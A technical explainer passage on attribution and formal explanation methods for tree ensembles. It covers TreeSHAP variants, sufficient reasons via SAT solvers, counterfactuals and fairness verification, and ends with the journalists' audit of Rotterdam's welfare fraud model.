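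where $R$ is what the leaf adds when one knows nothing, and $q_j$ is the number by which learning feature $j$ multiplies it. For the leaf above, $R$ is 1/4, $q$ is 0 for tenure and 2 for income, and tenure's share is $-\tfrac14 \int_0^1 (1+t)\,dt = -\tfrac38$, as before.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, computes the integral exactly from the polynomial's values at a few chosen points. A path with $d$ different features needs $d/2$ points, rounded up. The leaf above needs only the midpoint, $t = 1/2$.

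Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that eight points are enough in practice, even for very deep trees, because any remaining error is smaller than the computer's rounding error. On 12 XGBoost models, their program was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. For the slowest of these models, with 10,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, explaining 1,000 rows took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. Their program also remained stable on trees deeper than 32 levels, where TreeSHAP became unstable. XGBoost's developers have since merged the program into their library. The gains are larger for interaction values, which report the effect of each pair of features separately. The program computed these 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) had already extended the interaction calculation to groups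 of any size.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the acceptable error in advance and calculates how many integration points will guarantee it. On a survival model with 396,065 features, it cut the time per patient from 311 seconds to 0.36 with a tolerance of one millionth. That model was not a tree ensemble, and the time saving for trees is smaller because their paths contain few features. The guarantee covers integration error, but not error from rounding or from too small a reference sample.

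These programs are useful to an auditor who wants attributions for every customer of a bank. But they calculate the same quantity as TreeSHAP or its variants, so they do not help the auditor decide whether that quantity is the right one.

### The score is easy and the decision is hard

For the applicant in the example, debt has four times as much influence as income on the votes, but the two have equal influence on the decision. One tree uses only debt, whereas income appears only in tree 1, where it makes no difference if tenure is long. The decision rule is "tenure is long, or income is high and debt is low", in which income and debt are interchangeable.

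The shares in the votes don't determine the shares in the decision. If the lender began to require all three votes, the shares in the votes would stay the same, but the shares of tenure, debt and income in the decision would change from 5/24, 1/12 and 1/12 to 3/8, 3/8 and 0.

Lundberg and colleagues state that TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* (2024), say that their #P-hardness proof for voting forests refutes such claims. The two results are compatible because they concern different outputs. The earlier proofs add up the trees' values, which is valid for a vote count but not for a majority decision. An attribution from the usual software is therefore exact for the score and misleads only if someone presents it as an explanation of the decision.

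For boosted trees, the shares are normally in log-odds, so a lender can't directly describe them as percentage points of default risk. Mohammadi and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard in general, even for logistic regression.

An auditor who wants each feature's share in the decision can still calculate it by brute force when the model uses few features, or estimate it by sampling sets of features. For a large forest, it may be more useful to change the features with large shares in the score and check which changes alter the decision.

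### Credit for a feature the model never uses

When features are related, there are two ways to calculate the model's expected output from only some of the features, and choosing between them is difficult. The example avoided this choice because its coin tosses were independent.

The conditional method averages the output over the people in the data who share the known values. The interventional method keeps the person's known values, fills in the unknown ones from each reference row in turn, and averages the results:

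$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the person's values on the known features, and $X_{-S}$ for a reference row's values on the others.

Suppose that the lender replaces its forest with tree 3, which approves anyone with long tenure. The applicants come in equal numbers from the two age groups of the earlier example, where long tenure was found in nobody under 28 and in 60 per cent of those over 50, so the average approval rate is 30 per cent. An auditor adds a column for age and explains the refusal of a 25-year-old with short tenure, which leaves −0.3 to divide:

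| Method | Tenure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Interventional | −0.30 | 0 |

Under the conditional method, learning that the applicant is under 28 lowers the expected approval rate from 0.3 to 0, and so does learning that tenure is short. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering is assigned the whole drop, so averaging over the orderings gives each half, even though the model has no access to age. Under the interventional method, age is assigned zero because changing it never changes the output.

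The interventional values are the right ones for showing what the model does with its inputs. Conditional values can help find proxies, since the −0.15 for age is a sign that some column the model uses carries information about age. But they also credit part of the effect of the features the model uses to related features. If a model refused women directly and the table contained a form of address, the conditional method would divide the effect equally between sex and form of address. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting a feature's own effect on the model separately from its effect through related features. In one of its examples, a convict's race has no effect of its own.

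Like shuffling a column, however, the interventional method runs the model on people who don't exist, here 25-year-olds with long tenure.

### Which version of TreeSHAP

The TreeSHAP described above is the path-dependent version, which matches neither method exactly. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, it weights each branch by the proportion of training rows that took it. According to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), this amounts to assuming that the features the tree splits on are independent of the others. If they are not independent, the result can depend on how the tree arranges its splits.

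Tree 1 approves anyone with long tenure or high income, and it asks about tenure first. A tree that asked about income first could approve exactly the same people. Suppose that 40 per cent of applicants have long tenure and high income, 40 per cent have short tenure and low income, and the two mixed kinds make up 10 per cent each. For an applicant with short tenure and high income, whom both trees approve, the shares are:

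| Method | Tenure | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree asks about tenure first | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about income first | −0.05 | +0.45 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.05 | +0.45 |

The path-dependent version agrees with the conditional method for one tree and with the interventional method for the other. In a forest that contained both kinds of tree, it would give a mixture with no clear meaning. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function, yet the path-dependent version ranks their features differently for a considerable share of the data. The paper also shows that the path-dependent values need not approach either the conditional or the interventional ones, however large the data set.

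Mild correlation between features is enough to cause errors in path-dependent values. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) simulated two features with a correlation of 0.3. The path-dependent values differed clearly from the interventional ones, while another algorithm that used the same 500 rows came close to them.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why another version of TreeSHAP, the interventional one, can skip the sum over subsets. The program compares the applicant with one reference row at a time. Suppose the applicant has long tenure and high income, and the reference row has short tenure and low income. In tree 1, only a mixture of the reference row's tenure and the applicant's income reaches the leaf "tenure is short and income is high", so this leaf counts +1/2 for income and −1/2 for tenure. For any leaf and any pair of people,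 at most one such combination of the features on which they differ reaches the leaf, and a short formula gives the shares. The program adds these shares up over the leaves and averages over the reference rows.

The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of reference rows. With 500 trees of 64 leaves each and 1,000 rows, it takes about 32 million steps per applicant, some 28 times as many as the path-dependent version. Using fewer rows makes the result less precise. The software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. Filom and colleagues avoided this trade-off for CatBoost, whose trees use the same split at every node of a level. The model file already contains proportions computed from the full training set. Their program uses these to calculate the interventional values for all leaves in advance, then looks them up for each applicant.

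Lenders may not know which version they use. Wettenstein and colleagues call the path-dependent version the most widely used in practice, and it is the one built into XGBoost. Filom and colleagues report that the interventional version is the default in the TreeSHAP software's documentation. If a lender says only that it used "SHAP", the common name for these values, an auditor should ask which version it used.

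### The choice of reference data

Even with one method and one model, the attribution depends on the people with whom one compares the applicant. Ben, who has short tenure, high income and high debt, gets one vote. His interventional shares in that score are as follows, with all the kinds of applicant in each reference group equally common:

| Reference group | Average votes | Tenure | Debt | Income |
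|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.75 | −0.625 | −0.5 | +0.375 |
| Approved applicants | 2.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Applicants with short tenure | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Ben's tenure counts against him more than any other feature when he is compared with all applicants or with the approved ones. When he is compared with other people with short tenure, it doesn't count at all, and only his debt counts against him. Each row correctly divides the gap between Ben's score and a different average score. In the last row the gap is zero because two shares cancel out.

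Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two different attributions is correct. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend a checklist of assumptions to report, which is sensible but leaves open which assumptions to choose. In an audit, the question under investigation can often settle that choice. If the lender must explain why Ben was rejected when others were approved, the approved applicants are a natural reference group. If the auditor suspects that the model treats some recent graduates unfairly relative to others, the comparison should be with other recent graduates.

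Whoever supplies the model or the reference data can make attributions misleading.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove that exact interventional values for tree ensembles remain tractable for a wider class of reference distributions than plain samples of rows. These distributions can represent more complicated relationships between the features than current programs do. The paper also gives a theoretical result that, with enough parallel processors, the computing time would grow only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

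### From individual shares to a ranking

A fast program can attribute the scores of everybody in a data set, and analysts commonly average the results to rank the features. They average absolute values, because positive and negative shares would otherwise cancel. In the loan example, if all kinds of applicant are equally common, every feature's signed shares average zero. The average absolute shares in the votes are 0.75 for tenure, 0.5 for debt and 0.25 for income. For the decision, they are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. Debt therefore ranks above income when the analyst explains the votes, but ties with it when the analyst explains the decision.

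Unlike permutation importance, such a ranking needs no outcome labels, because it measures how far each feature moves the scores, not whether it makes them more accurate.

The average still combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters when it does. Lundberg and colleagues trained a boosted model on 14,407 participants in an American health survey to predict their risk of death over twenty years from 79 features. For each feature, they plotted one dot per person instead of a single bar. Many medical measurements with a low average were extremely important for a few people, and these rare effects always raised the predicted risk. The plots also showed that the same blood pressure added more risk for younger people than for older ones. An auditor can get a similar benefit by averaging each group separately. Income's average share in the lender's decision is 0.19 for applicants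 with short tenure and 0.06 for those with long tenure.

When outcome labels are available, the same algorithm can divide the model's error instead of its score. Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted the length of 147,000 hospital procedures. Partway through the data, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed abruptly at that point. The method also revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault, in which a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records affected the general anaesthesia column.

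### The objection from irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva make the more basic objection that even exact Shapley values can mislead about which features matter. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, even one larger than a relevant feature's. A relevant feature can also have a value of zero, because its effects in different orders cancel out. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof about wrong rankings to yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

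In the lender's forest, the only irreducible sufficient reason for Ben's refusal is "tenure is short and debt is high", so his income is irrelevant to the refusal. Yet with coin-toss reference data, income has a share of +1/12 in the decision.

The ranking goes wrong if most of the reference population has long tenure. The forest approves a graduate with short tenure, high income and low debt. The sufficient reason is "income is high and debt is low", so tenure is irrelevant. If 90 per cent of the reference population have long tenure, while income and debt are still coin tosses, the shares in the decision are −0.375 for tenure and +0.225 each for income and debt, so the irrelevant feature has the largest share in absolute value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with the same pattern, in which three features are relevant and the fourth, irrelevant feature has the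 largest Shapley value.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the −0.375 is a correct answer to a different question. In this population, 92.5 per cent of people are approved. Someone who knew only that the graduate had short tenure would estimate a 25 per cent chance of approval, then raise it to 100 per cent on learning the income and the debt. The attribution reflects these changes. The minus sign also shows that short tenure worked against the approval, so nobody should read short tenure as a reason for it.

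*Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects this use of the sign because an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the decision either. That is true of the graduate, whom the forest would also approve with long tenure. The reply therefore succeeds only if readers understand that the attribution describes a comparison with other people. A reader who assumes that the feature with the largest number decided the case will be wrong about the graduate. This matters when a lender gives applicants the top features on such a list as the reasons for its decision.

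Lundberg and colleagues offer some evidence that Shapley values match what people expect. They described 12 scenarios based on simple models, collected people's consensus on how to divide the credit, and found that Shapley values agreed with it every time. Agreement on simple scenarios shows that the numbers are intuitive, but not that readers will draw correct conclusions about a particular decision. It is also unclear how often the problem arises in models that lenders use, because the proofs show that such cases exist but don't measure how common they are.

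Li and colleagues make a different criticism of the rankings. They look for the set of features such that knowing only those features raises the expected output most, and knowing only the others lowers it most. They prove that, for some pairs of candidate sets, no test based on Shapley values can pick the better set more reliably than a coin toss, because the $p$ Shapley values cannot preserve everything about the $2^p$ possible sets. Their alternative, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches for the best set directly and derives a ranking from the search.

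In a comparison on nine data sets, TreeGrad-Ranker did much better than Shapley values on a test that reveals the features one at a time, in order of rank, and measures how quickly the expected output of a single decision tree rises. On a companion test that starts from the bottom of the ranking, it was about as good as the best alternatives. Some of its advantage comes from optimising a goal closely related to the two tests. It also lacks the property that lets TreeSHAP add its results over the trees.

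## Proving which features settled a decision

Shapley values compare a person with other people, but an auditor who has the model file can also prove which facts settled a case. A program translates the whole ensemble into constraints and searches for any possible applicant who shares certain facts with the person but gets the opposite decision. If no such applicant can exist, those facts are a sufficient reason for the decision.

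### Writing a forest as constraints

The constraints use two kinds of yes-or-no variable, one for thresholds and one for leaves. If the trees compare income with 20,000, 35,000 and 50,000, the program creates a variable for each threshold, such as "income is below 35,000". It adds constraints so that anyone below one threshold is also below the higher ones. An income of 31,000 becomes "below 35,000 but not below 20,000", which is all the forest uses about income.

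Each leaf gets a variable that is true exactly when an applicant meets the conditions on its path. In the lender's forest, let $T$, $I$ and $D$ stand for long tenure, high income and low debt. The leaves of trees 1, 2 and 3 are then

$$a_1 \leftrightarrow T, \quad a_2 \leftrightarrow (\neg T \wedge I), \quad a_3 \leftrightarrow (\neg T \wedge \neg I), \quad b_1 \leftrightarrow D, \quad b_2 \leftrightarrow \neg D, \quad c_1 \leftrightarrow T, \quad c_2 \leftrightarrow \neg T$$

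where $\leftrightarrow$ means "exactly when", $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The leaves that approve are $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $c_1$. To search for a refused applicant, the program adds the constraint that at most one tree approves:

$$a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + c_1 \le 1$$

The program then passes everything to a SAT (satisfiability) solver, which either finds values for the variables that meet all the constraints or proves that none exist. SAT solvers accept only logical statements, so the program must also translate the vote count into logic, using extra variables that work like a counting circuit. Izza and Marques-Silva devised such a translation for majority votes in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021). For a forest of 100 trees that predicts heart disease from 13 features, it produced 5,594 variables and 11,963 constraints.

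### Dropping one fact at a time

To find a sufficient reason, the program tries dropping facts one at a time, as with a single tree, but uses the solver to check whether the decision could change if only the remaining facts were fixed. If it could, the program keeps the fact, and the solver returns an example applicant as proof that the fact was necessary.

For the approved applicant with long tenure, high income and low debt, the two possible results arise as follows:

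| Fact to drop | Facts still fixed | Could the forest refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order A:** long tenure | high income, low debt | no | drop |
| high income | low debt | yes: short tenure, low income, low debt | keep |
| low debt | high income | yes: short tenure, high income, high debt | keep |
| **Order B:** high income | long tenure, low debt | no | drop |
| low debt | long tenure | no | drop |
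| long tenure | none | yes: short tenure, low income, high debt | keep |

Order A produces the reason "income is high and debt is low", and order B produces "tenure is long". Both reasons are minimal, meaning that no fact can be dropped from either.

One pass through the features is enough because a decision that can change with some feature values fixed can also change with fewer of them fixed. A value that was necessary while the program held five others fixed is therefore still necessary when it holds only three of those. Twenty features take twenty checks, although each check can be hard in the worst case.

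### What two reasons mean for an auditor

A lender can truthfully report either reason, but if it reports only one, the order in which its software tries the columns may have determined which.

The choice matters more for refusals. An applicant with short tenure, low income and high debt also has two minimal reasons, "tenure is short and income is low" and "tenure is short and debt is high". Suppose the lender tells her only the first. She finds a better-paid job and applies again with the same debt, and the forest refuses her again. The lender's explanation was correct, but it left out her debt, which she could have worked on.

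The solver can also list all the minimal reasons by finding the minimal sets of features to change that would reverse the decision. For this applicant, those sets are {tenure} and {income, debt}. Each of her two reasons contains at least one feature from each set, and no smaller group of facts does. This relation holds for every model, so a complete list of the reasons yields a complete list of the sets to change, and vice versa.

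The same relation gives a way to find the smallest reason. The program picks the smallest group of facts that includes at least one from every reversing set found so far, then uses the solver to check whether that group settles the decision. If it doesn't, the program uses the counterexample to find a new reversing set and tries again. For the approved applicant, it might try "income is high" first, find that changing tenure and debt together would reverse the approval, and then arrive at "tenure is long".

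A complete list of minimal reasons can be too long to use. If an applicant passes all 21 trees in the earlier forest of one-question trees, any 11 of the applicant's 21 facts are a minimal reason, which makes 352,716 reasons. An auditor can instead ask narrower questions, such as whether a particular fact belongs to every reason. It does if changing that fact alone can change the decision. For the refused applicant, this test shows that short tenure is in every reason and that neither income nor debt is.

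*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the score. An applicant with long tenure is certain to be approved, but may get two votes or three. If the lender offered a lower interest rate for three votes, the auditor would have to add the three-vote condition to the constraints, and the reason for the lower rate would be "tenure is long and debt is low".

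The guarantee also covers combinations of feature values that never occur, which can make reasons longer than necessary. Suppose the lender's website turns away everyone with short tenure and high debt before the forest scores them. If the auditor adds this as a constraint, "income is high" becomes a sufficient reason for approval on its own.

### Boosted trees

A boosted ensemble adds up positive and negative decimal weights, and translating such sums into pure logic takes a lot of computation. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using optimisation to check whether particular facts settled a decision. A MaxSAT solver finds the solution with the largest total weight among those that satisfy every compulsory constraint. To check a claimed reason for a refusal, the program fixes the facts in it and finds the highest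 score that any applicant with those facts could get. If even that score is below the threshold, the facts guarantee a refusal.

Suppose the auditor fixes only Ben's high debt in the lender's weighted version, where the trees have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Tree 2 then votes against him, and trees 1 and 3 can add at most 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5. High debt alone is therefore a sufficient reason. The solver can often stop early, because it only has to determine which side of the threshold the highest score falls on.

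### Running times and lengths

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their method on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features, using forests of 100 trees, each three to eight levels deep. On an ordinary laptop, finding one minimal reason took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. Their method was faster in 8,438 of 8,746 cases than Anchor, a widely used program that searches for approximately sufficient conditions by sampling and gives no guarantee. Anchor took about 14 times as long on average.

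Ignatiev and colleagues tested boosted trees on 21 datasets, with 50 trees per class, each three or four levels deep. The MaxSAT method took 3.2 seconds per case on average and at most 42 seconds. An older method, which passed the weighted sum to a solver that handles arithmetic, averaged 16.7 seconds and once took nearly 25 minutes. Anchor averaged 10.2 seconds.

The reasons are often long. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for forests of 100 trees, a reason contained on average 6 of the 13 features in the heart disease data, 18 of 57 in a spam dataset, and 36 of 60 in a sonar dataset. A list of 36 facts is a valid proof, but hardly anyone could use it as an explanation. These reasons are minimal, but testing the features in a different order might have produced shorter ones.

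Sets of changes that reverse a decision are much smaller. In the same study, the smallest such set averaged 1.8 features for forests with majority votes and 1.5 for boosted trees. Finding it took an average of 1.6 seconds for the forests and 4.3 seconds for the boosted trees, about three to five times as long as finding a set that was merely minimal.

Researchers disagree about how far these methods scale. Izza and colleagues say that the formulas grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, but think this is manageable for depths of two to six. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva say that the SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous, so they study ensembles of rules instead. Two of the three also worked on *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*. The experiments with 100 trees don't show how well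 the methods would work on a commercial model with 500 trees of depth six.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Izza and colleagues left one program, PyXAI, out of their comparison because an earlier study had found that it could return incorrect or redundant explanations. An auditor can test an explanation by generating random applicants who share the stated facts and running them through the original model to look for one who gets a different decision.

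### The nearest approved applicant

A set of features to change leaves open how far each must move and whether the person can move it. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, find the cheapest change with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the solver minimises a cost subject to constraints. If $\hat x$ holds the person's present values and $x$ the changed ones, a typical cost is

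$$\sum_i \Big( c_i^{+}\max(x_i-\hat x_i,\,0) + c_i^{-}\max(\hat x_i-x_i,\,0) \Big)$$

where $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the costs of raising and lowering feature $i$ by one unit.

The constraints encode the changed applicant's path through every tree. A variable $y_v$ equals 1 if the applicant passes through node $v$ and 0 otherwise. It is 1 at every root, and at each split its value must equal the sum of the values at the two nodes below, so the applicant takes exactly one path through each tree. Further constraints make these paths agree on the applicant's features. If the applicant takes the branch "income is at most 35,000" in one tree, they cannot take a branch that requires a higher income in any other tree. A last constraint requires the votes at the leaves the applicant reaches to add up to an approval.

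Parmentier and Vidal's program needs only one yes-or-no variable per level of each tree to choose the paths, so 100 trees of depth five need 500. Earlier programs used one for every leaf and every possible feature level.

Suppose that Ben has two years of tenure and 14,000 euros of debt, and that the forest treats ten years as long tenure and up to 10,000 euros as low debt. If each year of tenure and each 1,000 euros of debt has a difficulty score of 1, waiting eight years scores 8 and repaying 4,000 euros scores 4, so the program recommends repaying. If a year scored only 0.25, waiting would score 2 and the program would recommend that instead. The solution is optimal only for the chosen scores, and real applicants differ in what they find hard.

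Without further constraints, the program might advise a 60-year-old to become 40. Parmentier and Vidal give several ways to rule out such changes:

| Type of rule | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature cannot change | $x_i = \hat x_i$ | sex |
| The feature can only rise | $x_i \ge \hat x_i$ | age |
| One change requires another | $x_2 - \hat x_2 \ge x_1 - \hat x_1$ | eight more years of tenure make the applicant at least eight years older |
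| One fact implies another | $x_2 \ge x_1$ | anyone with a mortgage owns a home |
| Time or money is limited | $x_i - \hat x_i \le b$ | at most one more year of tenure |

With the last rule in place, the program no longer advises Ben to wait. If he could not reduce his debt either, the program would prove that no permitted change leads to approval. An auditor could run this check on every refused applicant and compare how many people in each group have no way to be approved.

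Parmentier and Vidal tested the method on eight datasets, with 20 people from each dataset and forests of 100 trees of depth five. It took 0.5 to 3 seconds per person on average, and even the hardest case with forests of 500 trees took less than two minutes. An earlier heuristic, which tweaks features until the decision flips, recommended changes 1.4 to 31.7 times as large as necessary. On two datasets it found no valid change.

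The smallest change often leads to an unrealistic applicant, because a forest's decisions are almost arbitrary where it has little data. To prevent this, Parmentier and Vidal added an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual rows end up alone after a few splits. They required the changed applicant to fall within the most typical 90 per cent of approved cases. On credit card default data, none of the 20 unconstrained solutions met this standard, and meeting it raised the average size of the change from 0.03 to 0.56. On German credit records, a quarter of the solutions met it, and the average rose from 0.09 to 1.13. Refused applicants who followed the unconstrained advice would thus have aimed for far easier targets than typical approved customers meet.

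Newer work focuses on speed. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) adds a constraint-programming method that works directly with features that have several possible values, and compares it with integer programming, SAT and MaxSAT on ten datasets. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) avoids solving a new program for each person by dividing the feature space once into regions that each have a single decision, as an equivalent tree does, then looking up the nearest region with the opposite decision. This suits a lender that answers many customers, provided that the ensemble is small enough to divide up.

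### Two copies of the forest

A solver can also test whether a protected attribute ever changes a decision. The auditor writes down two copies of the forest and gives them the same values for every feature except the protected one. For a forest with an odd number of trees, $M$, the solver then looks for two applicants $x$ and $x'$ such that

$$x_j = x'_j \ \text{ for every unprotected feature } j, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m(x) \ge \frac{M+1}{2}, \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m(x') \le \frac{M-1}{2}$$

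where $v_m$ is 1 if tree $m$ approves and 0 if it refuses. The first copy must approve and the second must refuse.

Suppose the lender changes tree 2 so that it approves anyone who has low debt or is married. The other two trees both approve applicants with long tenure and both refuse those with short tenure and low income, so tree 2 affects the decision only for applicants with short tenure and high income. Among these, marital status matters only if debt is high. The solver therefore returns an applicant with short tenure, high income and high debt, whom the forest approves if married and refuses if single. Ben, who is single, fits this description.

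Changing marital status in a sample of real rows would reveal this only if the sample included somebody like Ben. A sample can't prove that no such case exists, but the solver can, because it covers every combination. It can also prove that a column never changes a decision even though some trees use it.

Izza and colleagues ran this test on four forests of 100 trees:

| Dataset | Protected attributes | Accuracy | Time | Does a pair exist? |
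|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | race, gender | 78.4% | 0.13 s | yes |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | race, gender | 58.8% | 0.07 s | yes |
| Ricci (firefighters' promotions) | race | 100% | 0.05 s | yes |
| German Credit | age, gender | 70.0% | 0.42 s | no |

They describe the German Credit forest as fair and the other three as unfair. But 70 per cent of the people in the German Credit data were good risks, so a model that approved everybody would have the same accuracy and would pass the test automatically. An auditor should check how often a forest refuses applicants before treating a pass as evidence of fairness.

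Some verification programs give approximate answers. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes one that reports a set of regions containing every case in which a protected attribute might matter, and possibly other cases. If it reports no regions, that proves the attribute never matters, but a reported region may be a false alarm.

Even the exact test misses proxies. The lender's original forest passes a test for age because it has no age column, although it favours older applicants through tenure. If the auditor let tenure differ as well, the solver would find a pair of applicants who are treated differently, but it could not decide whether tenure is a legitimate reason for the difference. A model that relies only on the form of address will also pass a test that changes only sex, unless the auditor lets both columns differ between the two copies.

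A single pair doesn't show how many people the attribute affects. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the feature space in which changing selected features can flip the decision, but a region may contain many people or few. The altered forest treats married and single applicants differently for one of eight kinds of applicant, and that kind might make up 1 per cent of the lender's customers or 40 per cent.

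The pair may also include a person who could not plausibly exist. The Adult census records usually include a column for a person's role in the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only the gender of a husband produces a female husband, and a forest's prediction for such a row is little evidence of how it treats women. The auditor can add a constraint that forbids the combination, rerun the solver, and repeat this until it returns a believable pair or proves that none is left. Each constraint needs a justification, because a rule that excludes unusual but real people would also hide any unequal treatment of them.

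## Two audited welfare models: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

So far, researchers have mostly run exhaustive tests on public data sets. When journalists audited a large tree ensemble that a city had used on its residents, they used a simpler method. They ran real and altered rows through the model and counted how many people it placed in the high-risk group.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture to pick welfare recipients for investigation. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to hand in documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative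 newsroom, published its audit of the model with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

The model is a gradient boosting machine with 500 trees of up to nine questions each, which gives up to 5,000 rules. Its 315 variables include age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

### How the auditors got the model

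Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the material. It sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it this level of access. The city first released the source code, a list of variables with their importance scores, its own evaluations of the model and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the partial audit of data quality, reliability and accuracy that the journalists could carry out with these documents and code. The city handed over the trained model later, after agreeing to do so in autumn 2022.

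Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of histograms instead. The page's source code contained the rows behind the histograms, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. The journalists kept the rows for their analysis, arguing that the public interest justified it. The rows did not include the outcome labels, which record whether an investigation found a violation, and the city withheld those.

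| Material | What the auditors learned from it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Variable list with importance scores | About 20 variables concern language; age is nearly three times as important as the next variable | Whether being young raises or lowers the score |
| Source code | How the city trained the model; which variables depend on each other | How the model treats a particular person |
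| The city's evaluations | The model found violations 50 per cent better than random selection | Whether it was equally accurate for each group |
| Model file | The score of any row, real or invented | Which rows describe real people |
| Training rows | Who scores high; how few young people the data contain | Whether those people had broken the rules |
| Outcome labels | Nothing, because the city withheld them | How often the model was wrong about each group |

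Such access is rare. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that agencies in the United States regularly reject requests by citing trade secrets. Even in Rotterdam, six years passed between the model's introduction and the first full public account of how it worked.

### Comparing groups and changing one feature

The auditors asked two questions that need different tests: whether people with a given characteristic get high scores more often, and whether the model raises their scores because of that characteristic.

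A group comparison answers the question about who scores high. It checks whether

$$P(d=1 \mid G=1) = P(d=1 \mid G=0)$$

where $d=1$ means that a person is in the high-risk group and $G$ marks membership of, say, the group of parents. The auditors scored the real training rows and counted the people above a threshold, which they set so that 10 per cent of all the rows exceeded it. Rotterdam itself had no fixed threshold, because it ranked people against each other. An auditor who wanted to prove which facts led to one person's selection would therefore have needed that year's scores for everybody else.

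The question about the model's own contribution requires people who differ only in the characteristic:

$$P(d=1 \mid G=1,\, C=c) = P(d=1 \mid G=0,\, C=c)$$

Here $C$ stands for all the other characteristics. With 315 variables, hardly any two real people match on everything else, so the auditors created matches by making two copies of the whole training set, setting everyone's gender to man in one and woman in the other, and scoring both. Any difference in scores between the copies comes from the gender column alone. Partial dependence curves use the same calculation. The auditors applied it to both the average score and the share of people above the threshold.

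The two tests can give very different figures for the same model. In the altered version of the lender's forest, tree 2 approves anyone who has low debt or is married. Suppose that half of the applicants are married, that 60 per cent of married applicants and 30 per cent of single ones have long tenure, and that income and debt are each equally likely to be high or low, independently of everything else. The forest then approves 80 per cent of married applicants and 47.5 per cent of single ones, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. If the auditor instead makes two copies of the data, marking everyone as married in one and single in the other, the forest approves 72.5 per cent of the first copy and 58.75 per cent of the second, a gap of about 14 points. The remaining 19 points arise because married applicants more often have long tenure.

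In Rotterdam the auditors found the following:

| Characteristic | Real groups | Copies that differ only in this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | Parents over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7 | Parents of one child over-represented by a factor of 1.09 |
| Gender | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Women's average score almost 0.02 higher; women 1.25 times as likely to be in the high-risk group |
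| Dutch language requirement | People who had not passed almost twice as likely to be in the group | More than 1.5 times as likely |

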